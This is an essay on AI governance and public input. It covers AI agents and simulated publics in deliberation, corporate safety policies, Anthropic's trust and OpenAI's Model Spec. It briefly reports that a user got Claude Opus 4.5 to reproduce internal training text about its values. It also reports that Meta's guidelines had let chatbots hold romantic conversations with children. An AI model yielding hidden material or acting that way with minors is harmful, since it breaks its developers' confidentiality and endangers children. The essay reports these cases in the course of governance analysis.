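746 Americans each tried three ways of setting an AI budget: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent in their place, and giving an interview to a single model that wrote the policy alone. They rated these 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of ten. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the most favourable of their three satisfaction measures. By the same calculation, agents closed 58% of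 the gap when people compared the processes directly and 40% in ratings given during the sessions.

Participants' own budgets shifted by 15.4 points when they took part and by 13.9 when an agent took their place, so people can reconsider their views without joining the discussion. But the other four members of every group were AI characters, so the study cannot show how agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to choose between agents and a discussion with other people, which they hadn't tried. Four in five were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

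Agents may also drift from the views of the people they represent. *Habermolt* describes a public website where agents join deliberations while their users are away. Opinions that agents wrote from stored notes were more alike (0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), though the second group had only 33 opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Users can correct or withdraw an opinion only after their agent has given it on their behalf.

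### Simulated answers and real ones

An agent could represent someone well without using that person's words. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge agents by whether the group ends up with an equivalent outcome. In simplified form, the error is

$$D = \max_{\tau}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{people}, \tau],\ \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{agents}, \tau]\big)$$

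where *v* lists how much each participant values the outcome, *τ* is the procedure for reaching a decision and *L* measures the difference between the two results. A perfect set of agents has an error of zero under every procedure.

Jarrett and colleagues trained models on data from 1,828 people in the UK who had criticised draft group statements, then tested the models on data from 462 others. When the trained models wrote everyone's critiques, the final statements were about as valuable to participants as when they wrote their own. However, another model estimated that value, and the participants had still written their own initial opinions. The critiques also varied in quality. One participant warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger model wrote a critique that made the same point, while the smaller one wrote only agreement with the draft and praise for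 its nuance.

A cheaper method, silicon sampling, needs no special training. As *Tastes without distinction* (2026) explains, researchers describe a survey respondent to a model, ask it to answer the survey as that person, and compare its answers with the real ones. Early work in 2023 reproduced the overall results of some surveys, but later studies found that accuracy depends on whom the model imitates. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

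Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, put eight policy questions to 640 simulated Koreans and compared the answers with national surveys. The average gap ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points across six models. The main model's simulation did not help predict which of two groups was more supportive in reality. It matched the survey in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. It also understated differences within groups. Two simulated people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people.

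Jang and colleagues also simulated a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from real respondents' records, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments and had them debate in groups of six. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side:

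| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After the information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After deliberation | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but every simulation run with the six models ended with a majority for halting it.

The agents' debates contributed little to this result. Agents that never saw one another's messages ended within nine points of those that did. An argument also persuaded fewer agents when the researchers attributed it to another participant than when they gave no source. When they presented it as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% of agents switched sides.

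The simulation was simpler than the real event, which included three days of discussion with experts and moderators. Each agent's profile contained only five traits, and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. An improved simulation might perform better, but a fuller life story did not help in the survey test, where the average gap was 30 points with basic traits and 31 with a full profile.

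### The models' own values

When a simulated person's profile doesn't determine an answer, the model may default to its usual view. In July 2026, The Economist measured these views by asking 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, which has covered more than 100 countries since 1981. The questions place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from valuing security to valuing personal freedom. According to Landemore, some models were more secular or more individualist than any of the 88 countries in the comparison, and the models' answers tended to be less morally diverse than the world's.

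*More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) also quotes extracts reporting that most models leaned left on American political questions, at least in English. Training text affects the answers too. A model trained only on writing from before 1931 rated God as extremely important and described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain".

Using models from several companies may not give organisers a range of values. Tunguz (2026) notes that a model's maker was a weak guide to its position. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were nearly identical, while two DeepSeek models were far apart. Asking in more languages may not be enough either. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that one model's moral judgements varied with the language of the question but still matched those of rich Western democracies best.

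The Economist asked models for their own answers rather than asking them to play citizens, so its comparison doesn't directly measure how accurate a simulated public would be. Jang and colleagues tested both approaches. Without a profile, their main model's answers differed from the Korean surveys by 41 points, and giving it a profile removed only about a quarter of that error.

### The instant assembly

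Better models may correct these errors. Suppose a future model can predict in one minute exactly what a citizens' assembly would conclude after six weeks, including its reasons and its dissents. Suppose also that a developer must decide this week whether to release a new system. Would the prediction have the same authority as a real assembly's verdict?

One reason to say yes is that an official who would follow the assembly's report in six weeks can read the same report today. If the new system would help doctors treat a deadly disease, waiting means more patients die. If a dangerous system is already running, waiting leaves people exposed to it for longer. By Jarrett and colleagues' definition, the model would be a perfect representative.

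In a simulated assembly, no citizens would learn by taking part. A real assembly leaves behind a hundred or so people who understand the question and can explain the answer to others. The loss is real but limited, since a hundred people are a tiny part of a country and a government can inform the public in other ways.

Nobody would have changed their mind either. Suppose 40% of the public supports the release today, and the model predicts that 60% would support it after deliberating. Opponents would have to accept a view they might have reached in discussions that never took place. Outsiders have to accept a real assembly's judgement too, but they can question members who once shared their doubts. Landemore argues that legitimacy rests on reasons people can evaluate, and that models could supply such reasons. That would narrow the difference, although no one could vouch for the reasons from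 experience.

People also haven't agreed to let a model decide for them. Members of an assembly can decline the invitation or walk out. The public could consent by voting in advance to let the model settle certain questions, much as it hands decisions to elected representatives. But voters can remove representatives, so they would need a way to withdraw the model's power too.

Accountability is harder to supply. If the release goes wrong, someone has to explain the decision and put things right. The predicted members cannot do this because they decided nothing. The official who followed the prediction can, but then the decision rests on the official's authority, and the prediction served only as advice.

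A perfect prediction of what the public would decide could justify acting when there is no time to ask, but the prediction would not be the public's decision. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask if the patient is awake and there is time. Only in an emergency, such as when the patient is unconscious and bleeding, can the surgeon operate without asking and answer for it afterwards.

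People seem to want more from taking part than an accurate result. In Anthis and colleagues' study, how accurately participants thought their agent had represented them explained almost none of their preference for joining the discussion themselves. This finding concerns satisfaction rather than authority, but it suggests that better predictions alone would not make people content to let an agent take their place.

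It would also be hard to confirm that the model was perfect. The only direct test is to hold real assemblies and compare their results with the model's. Even if the model matched 20 assemblies in a row, its true error rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If governments then stopped holding assemblies, nobody could tell whether the model was still accurate as people and technology changed.

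### Slowing people down on purpose

In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) worry that pursuing efficiency could weaken inclusiveness, citizens' control, considered judgement and transparency. They argue that organisers should sometimes add "meaningful frictions", obstacles that make people stop and think.

They tried this in four workshops in late 2024, each lasting two and a half to five hours. The subject was how the European Union could support workers as AI changes the labour market. The Brussels workshop had about 30 people, mostly from policymaking bodies and civil society. Madrid had 12 people recruited through a charity, Kraków had 16 economics students, and Dublin had 12 people from technology and design.

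Participants could ask the chatbot a question only after the whole group had agreed on the wording. This led them to discuss what they needed to know before moving on to solutions. The chatbot also disclosed its 30 sources and let participants choose among them. In Kraków people rejected government sources, while in Madrid they were wary of the news media. The chatbot answered in dry, one-page policy notes, which participants searched for omissions and contradictions.

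A quiz assigned each person one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic" or "worker advocate", and the chatbot adjusted its answers to match. Many participants objected that the types were crude and divisive. A simulated public also reduces people to profiles, but the people it is supposed to represent aren't there to object.

The evidence that friction helps is thin. It comes from field notes and facilitators' accounts, without a comparison group, and the organisers did not select participants by lottery. Some unplanned software faults also slowed people down, but these only frustrated them. The workshops show that friction can start a useful discussion, but not that it produces better decisions. However, all of these exercises fitted into a few hours, so removing them would barely shorten a six-month process.

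### What simulation can still do

Organisers could use simulated discussions to rehearse an agenda. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) suggests staging them to anticipate arguments before real participants arrive. During a debate, Jang and colleagues' agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Organisers could compare these reasons with a draft briefing to find what it missed. They would still need to ask people, because nobody has shown that the agents' arguments cover the ones real citizens would raise.

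A developer or regulator could also run a quick simulation of each upcoming decision to flag those that need a real assembly. Disagreement among the simulated citizens would be a reason to ask the public, but their agreement would not justify skipping that step. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, 98% of the simulated citizens preferred one of two housing policies, while real Koreans split 53 to 47.

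Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could discuss confidential information that companies won't share with the public. This might help with decisions about unreleased models, where secrecy leaves outsiders little time to respond. But people couldn't check how their agents used information that they themselves weren't allowed to see, so an independent auditor would have to check for them.

Simulation can also make consultation easier to rig. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns against passing off simulated answers as public opinion and against using simulated publics to test manipulative messages. A company could try hundreds of wordings of a question on a simulated public, then ask real people the one most likely to produce the answer it wanted. Requiring organisers to publish every wording they tested would make this easier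 to detect.

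## The difference between being consulted and having authority

A company can ask a representative group a fair question, receive a careful answer and then ignore it. How much the answer counts depends on what the company promised before it asked.

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation, arranged such promises as a ladder. She classed informing and consulting people as tokenism, because officials can listen politely and then do what they had planned. For decisions about AI, a ladder of five rungs is enough. Suppose a developer has to decide whether its chatbot may try to change people's political opinions:

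- Informing. The developer announces its rule.
- Consultation. It asks the public for views but keeps full freedom to disregard them.
- A duty to reply. It must answer each recommendation and give reasons, but it may still refuse.
- A vetoable decision. A public body writes the rule, which takes effect unless the developer rejects it through a procedure, or on grounds, fixed in advance.
- A binding decision. The developer must adopt the rule even if it disagrees.

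A duty to reply may look weak, but it leaves a written record that outsiders can compare with what the developer later does.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a six-level scale for how much power has passed from an authority that can decide alone to a democratic process. They took the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine. Their running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

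| Level | Test | Who sets the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone | The company writes them |
| L1 | A public process informs the authority, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask | The public makes recommendations, and the company turns them into rules as it sees fit |
| L2 | The process produces a complete decision, which the authority can amend or veto only by a procedure or criteria set beforehand | The public writes them, and they apply unless the company vetoes them |
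| L3 | The authority cannot veto the decision if it is feasible and within the agreed remit | The public writes them, and they apply |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when a condition set beforehand is met | The public revises them at set moments, such as before a new model's deployment |
| L5 | A democratic system, with checks and balances, also decides when and how such processes run | The public controls the rules and the procedure for changing them |

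A company can be at different levels for different decisions, such as L2 for releasing models and L4 for the rules on their behaviour. The scale has no separate level for a duty to reply, so an authority that must publicly answer every recommendation stays at L1, the same level as one that runs a survey and files the results.

L4 could save time in securing a mandate, where AI tools save none. If a company has already committed to start a process whenever a certain condition arises, nobody has to spend months persuading it to grant one. Decisions at L3 and above can also include an end date. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision might bind for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark.

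They don't recommend the highest level for everything. In their questions for choosing a level, emergencies and fast-changing conditions are reasons to aim lower, although a repeated process can adapt to some change.

The levels measure how much power a public process has, not whether it deserves that power. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess process quality separately, on six points: whether the people deciding represent the population, whether they are well informed, whether they deliberate, whether their decision is specific enough to carry out, whether the process withstands manipulation and poor conditions, and whether outsiders can understand and verify it. They also ask whether the authority can bind itself, technically and legally, and whether the public trusts the process. They warn that giving a weak process more power can lock in a bad decision.

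Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, shows why both measures are necessary. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which puts them at L4, while its broader policy opinions are only advice. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim for representative samples but have no power beyond L1. Two of the paper's authors worked at Meta, and to their credit, the paper doesn't rate the company's forums more generously.

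### Company experiments with public input

OpenAI's 2023 grant programme gave each of its ten teams $100,000 to build a prototype. OpenAI stated in the call for applications that the experiments were not intended to bind its decisions, at least for now. The teams produced useful methods, including the two-week process of Konya and colleagues, but no rules that OpenAI had to adopt.

The same year, Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to govern technology. About 1,000 people, roughly representative of the United States, used Polis to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles and trained a research model on the result. According to Landemore, the model's answers were in some areas less biased than those of the standard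 model, which followed principles written inside the company.

The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. Ovadya and colleagues report that the company trained a model it released using one of the public's clauses, which encouraged respect for disability rights. They place the experiment at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's principles.

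Meta held two Community Forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, both run much like deliberative polls. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the lab's associate director, puts the total at 1,500 people from six countries, while Landemore counts more than 1,000 at each forum. Siu reports that participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. Meta would hardly have had to change its plans in response to that finding.

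In August 2025, after both forums, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta then removed those passages. A representative forum would very probably have rejected them, but at L1 the company chooses what to ask. Siu cites the reporting as a reminder that a small group decides such rules behind closed doors.

The same month, OpenAI returned to public input with *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. Participants didn't read the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of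 the time.

This figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, random rankings would agree with people's half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, which could have brought its rankings closer to people's. Participants also worked alone, so the study collected opinions without deliberation.

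The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned them into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest, without first checking the final proposals with participants. The company says it is less likely to change rules that are higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

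OpenAI was cautious because someone judging a single conversation may see no harm in a persuasive political message, while a reviewer has to consider millions of them. But a citizens' assembly could have heard about the risk of such messages at scale and weighed it. The study's design kept participants from considering the risk, and OpenAI then cited the risk as a reason not to rely on their answers alone.

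### Who wrote the two rulebooks

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for the model. It lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks external reviewers for their contributions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named outsiders, two of them Catholic clergy. Landemore objects that the tens of millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing it.

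Anthropic had also built a product with the constitution before the public could read and criticise the official version. Willison recounts that in late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its own values. Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, confirmed that Anthropic had used the text in training.

Anthropic collects views from users. It published the results of its AI-run interviews in March 2026, two months after it published the constitution. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how the company turns such research into changes to Claude's behaviour. This is still L1, because Anthropic decides which findings to act on.

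OpenAI's rulebook has more authors, but they are also insiders. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the writing process an "open internal process". Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since 2024. It gathers that feedback through forms, published criticism and projects such as the 2025 study.

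On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. By the company's account, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. OpenAI asked after publishing the text, so any answers can affect only a later version.

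Some of OpenAI's changes to its Model Spec did not require technical knowledge to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new texts and finds that OpenAI removed the sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. The company described this as retiring style guidance. A public body could have debated in an afternoon whether loving humanity is a matter of style. Mowshowitz thinks it is not and would have given it a higher place.

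Timing would be harder for the detailed rules. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models, which is less time than an average deliberation takes. A panel asked about the wording of a rule on AI agents, for example, might report after OpenAI had rewritten it. However, Mowshowitz found that the October revision left the Spec's "red line" principles, the company's most basic commitments, unchanged, so a judgement on those could have stayed relevant.

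### Three government consultations

Governments don't necessarily listen better than companies do. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia asked for written comments on AI policy.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | A national roadmap for adopting AI | Safe and responsible AI |
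| Open for comment | 36 days, February to March 2024 | 8 days, January to February 2024 | 64 days, June to August 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510, of which 447 were public |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% |
| Next document | A report about four months after closing | The final roadmap, 6 days after closing | An interim response, 166 days after closing |
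| Documented effect of comments | None | None; the draft's structure and content stayed the same | A temporary group of expert advisers |

The American consultation drew about one comment per million people. Its notice contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. Australia tried harder, holding eleven roundtables and an online town hall for 345 people.

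Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none was truly responsive. The evidence is strong for Colombia. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final roadmap didn't mark any changes that came from the consultation. Their conclusion seems harsh on Australia, which responded to particular submissions and linked the concerns it had heard to specific measures. Still, the expert group Australia created is a modest result, and the government might have created it without the consultation.

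Colombia was also by far the fastest, taking two weeks from opening the consultation to publishing the final text. A consultation can be very quick if nobody has to act on the answers, so speed is a poor sign of success unless the result also had some effect.

### What would have happened otherwise

One way to test influence is to ask what the decision-maker would have done without the public's answer. Let *D(x)* be the decision that follows when the public answers *x*, and *D(∅)* the decision if nobody had asked. The answer had influence if

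$$D(x) \neq D(\varnothing)$$

Authority is a stronger condition. The public has it if

$$D(x) = x \quad \text{for every } x \text{ within its remit}$$

Suppose a developer plans to stop its chatbot from writing campaign advertisements, and a public panel recommends the same thing. The panel had no influence, because the developer would have done this anyway. But the panel still had authority if the developer had promised to follow whatever it decided. Without that promise, the developer could have ignored the opposite recommendation.

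Agreement between the public and a decision-maker is little evidence that the public influenced the decision. In the American consultation, anonymous commenters strongly favoured open AI models, and the government's report in July 2024 advised against restricting them for the time being. The commenters may have persuaded officials, or officials may have already held that view. The 80% agreement between people's answers and OpenAI's Spec is similarly weak evidence of influence. The cases where people disagreed with the Spec are a better test, and the changes OpenAI adopted are evidence that some of those answers mattered.

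Anthropic's 2023 experiment allows the clearest comparison, because its standard model shows roughly what the company would have built without the public. The public's principles changed how the research model answered, but their only documented effect on the company's released models is a single clause. Colombia's draft also serves as a baseline, and the final roadmap barely differs from it. Meta's forums have no similar baseline, and neither Siu nor Landemore names a product decision that Meta would have made differently without the forums.

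Before a public body reports, decision-makers could make the test easier by writing down what they intend to do and leaving the note with an outside auditor. This would take an hour or so and wouldn't delay anything. But a company could write down an extreme plan it never meant to follow, then appear to give way. The note also wouldn't record any influence the public had before it was written, as when a company drops a bad idea because it knows an assembly will ask about it.

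### Cover or preparation

Arnstein thought consultation without power let officials claim they had considered every side while only some sides benefited. A developer can do the same by pointing to its 1,000 participants when critics accuse it of deciding alone, even if their answers changed nothing. Ovadya and colleagues include a chance of less criticism among the factors a company might consider when deciding whether to share power. At L1, a company might avoid some of that criticism while keeping all of its power.

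A consultation can give an authority political cover only if people believe it could influence the decision, and many don't. According to OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite, an average of 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. A consultation that changes nothing may therefore reduce trust in the authority that held it. It can also make people less willing to take part when a later process offers them real power.

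Ovadya and colleagues defend gradual steps because companies, the organisations that run public processes, and the public all need to build what they call "democratic muscle". Taking on too much at once can backfire. If a company bound itself to its first public process and the result was unworkable, it would probably not try again. They also argue that a shared scale makes exaggeration easier to spot, because people can ask a company that claims to have democratised its decisions which level it has reached.

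The experiments since 2023 support part of this defence. Organisers have learned to recruit across many countries, to turn public principles into training material and to compare the resulting models. A binding process would need these skills too. But even this progress has not been steady, since OpenAI's 2025 study left out the discussion that some of its 2023 grantees had included.

The evidence that advisory work creates a norm of sharing power is much weaker. If it did, companies should have moved up the levels as they gained experience. None of the experiments on AI by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta rose above L1, and Anthropic's 2026 constitution had less visible public input than its 2023 research model. Three years may be too short for a norm to form, but Siu, who has organised many such forums, writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to give companies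 incentives to do more.

Pilots are easier to defend as preparation if the company says what they are preparing for. OpenAI could move to L2, for example, by announcing that a public panel will write the next version of some of the Spec's default rules, subject to a veto on published grounds. Users can already override many of these defaults, so a mistake would do limited harm and a later revision could correct it. L3 would require a duty that OpenAI could not drop when it disagreed, which a public promise alone does not create.

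## Ways to bind companies from within

A company can make a promise binding by writing it into its charter, giving an outsider special voting rights, setting up a trust or signing a contract. The strength of the commitment depends on what triggers it, who can enforce it and who can undo it. Its value to the public also depends on how fast it works and what role a public body could have.

### Safety policies

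In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Any change to the policy needed board approval, after consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the company's October 2026 stock-market filing, in which Anthropic says it will admit outside evaluators on its own but makes the rest of its plan for pacing development depend on the whole industry.

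OpenAI loosened its policy too. Under its Preparedness Framework of December 2023, it would release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and would continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the dangers it tracked. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it promised to say so publicly. OpenAI still slowed work on Astra under the framework in August 2026, but it alone judged when the model had come too close to the threshold and when work could speed up again.

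These policies work quickly because staff can apply them as soon as a test result comes in. Outsiders can do little but complain if a company breaks or weakens one. Companies need some freedom to amend them, since tests and thresholds go out of date within months, but they could share that power. A developer could keep the right to tighten its policy at once, but agree to loosen it only after a public panel had reviewed the change.

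### Public benefit status

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty applies to every board decision, but the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets.

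Only shareholders can sue over that balance. In a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, about 24,100 shares would have been enough. A citizens' group with a generous donor could buy enough shares to sue, but it would probably lose, because Delaware law protects directors whose decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not plainly irrational.

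Public benefit corporation status gives more help to directors who already want to put safety first. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, cites an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. When Elon Musk made a very high offer for Twitter in 2022, its directors had to put the price first, even if they thought Musk would be a bad owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. A company can give up the status if its board and a majority of shareholder votes approve, unless its charter requires more.

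### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust holds a single share, called Class T, through which people with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue the company's public purpose rather than the interests of particular beneficiaries.

The trust cannot fill that majority of seats alone. Since the stock listing on 19 November 2026, the seven co-founders have held another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and lets them fill three of the seven board seats. The trust fills three more by itself. According to Ortutay, it also nominates the seventh director, but a board committee must approve that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. KSL's *Who controls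 powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Anthropic is using an exemption from stock-exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. Filling the deciding seat will therefore probably require the agreement of both the founders and the trust.

If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could not forbid it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They could advise the company or replace the directors they elected, but three new directors would still need a fourth vote. Gadinis likewise writes that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority". *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, says the trust can block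 important decisions, but adds that its terms were undisclosed.

The trust has not always used its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so the trust had no working majority for about five months.

It is also unclear how secure the trust is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that shareholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish it. In October, loops found nothing in the charter that would let shareholders do this without the trust's consent, and guessed that any such power must lie in the unpublished trust agreement. Mowshowitz read the filing three weeks later and concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Ordinary investors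 can't, even after the listing, because the founders outvote them all.

The trust's position should improve with time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share lapses once the number of founders still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it serves good corporate governance rather than AI safety. In October, its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

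A public body could help choose the trust's members. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote for renewable one-year terms, and one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees could ask a panel chosen by lot to fill that vacancy from a list of qualified candidates. This would take months, but the choice is not urgent, and once appointed, the new trustee could act as fast as the others.

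### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI's structure gives public officials a role in enforcement. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged the change in court. They let it go ahead after OpenAI made several commitments to them.

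Under these undertakings, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, in decisions about safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own standards. OpenAI must also give notice of significant changes to its governance. The committee could act within a day. The attorneys general are slower and spent about a year examining the restructuring, but they answer to voters and can sue OpenAI without owning shares.

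Private enforcement has gone less well. Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its original non-profit mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that a federal court had dismissed the case after a weeks-long trial and Musk planned to appeal.

One weakness of the arrangement is that people who serve on both the Foundation's board and the company's in effect supervise themselves. At the start, almost all the Foundation's directors served on both, and the undertakings required only two who did not, after a one-year grace period. The next time OpenAI needs the attorneys general not to object to something, they could ask for a citizens' panel to advise the safety committee or choose one of its members.

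### Meta's Oversight Board

The nearest working precedent for a binding outside body is Meta's Oversight Board, which has ruled on posts since January 2021. Meta pays for it through an irrevocable trust, and its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. A case begins when a user appeals against Meta's treatment of a post or when Meta refers a post to the board. The board normally has 90 days to decide. Meta must then carry out the ruling within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these recommendations within 60 days but may reject them.

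This difference mattered in a 2023 case. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, had threatened opponents with violence in a video, and Meta had left it up as newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

The board can decide urgent cases in 48 hours to 30 days. It first did this in December 2023, for two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas, and ruled 12 days after announcing the cases. By then, Meta had restored both posts because the board had selected them. A body with binding power can evidently change a company's behaviour before it issues a ruling.

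In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board received about 400,000 appeals and published 53 decisions, so its rulings directly affect very few posts. Its recommendations reach further. It had made more than 300 by the end of 2025, and by the board's count, Meta had adopted or made progress on about three quarters of them. But Meta can still rewrite its policies without the board's approval. In January 2025 the company ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised the changes as hasty but could not reverse them. In January 2026 the board took its first case on the permanent removal of an account.

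If an AI company copied this model closely, outsiders could overrule a chatbot's answer to one user but not the decision to train or release the chatbot. The company would do better to give a citizens' body binding power over a few important rules. The model's deadlines are worth keeping, though, since Meta has 60 days to answer a recommendation, while Melbourne's council took seven months to answer its citizens' panel.

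### Evaluators inside the company

Enforcing a company's promises requires knowing when it breaks them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside staff with the kind of access employees have. Amodei wants them to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by November, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

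Earlier reviewers relied more on what a company chose to show them. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The reviewers warned that this process would not hold up if a developer tried to game it. Evaluators working on site could notice a problem within days, while outside reviews can take months.

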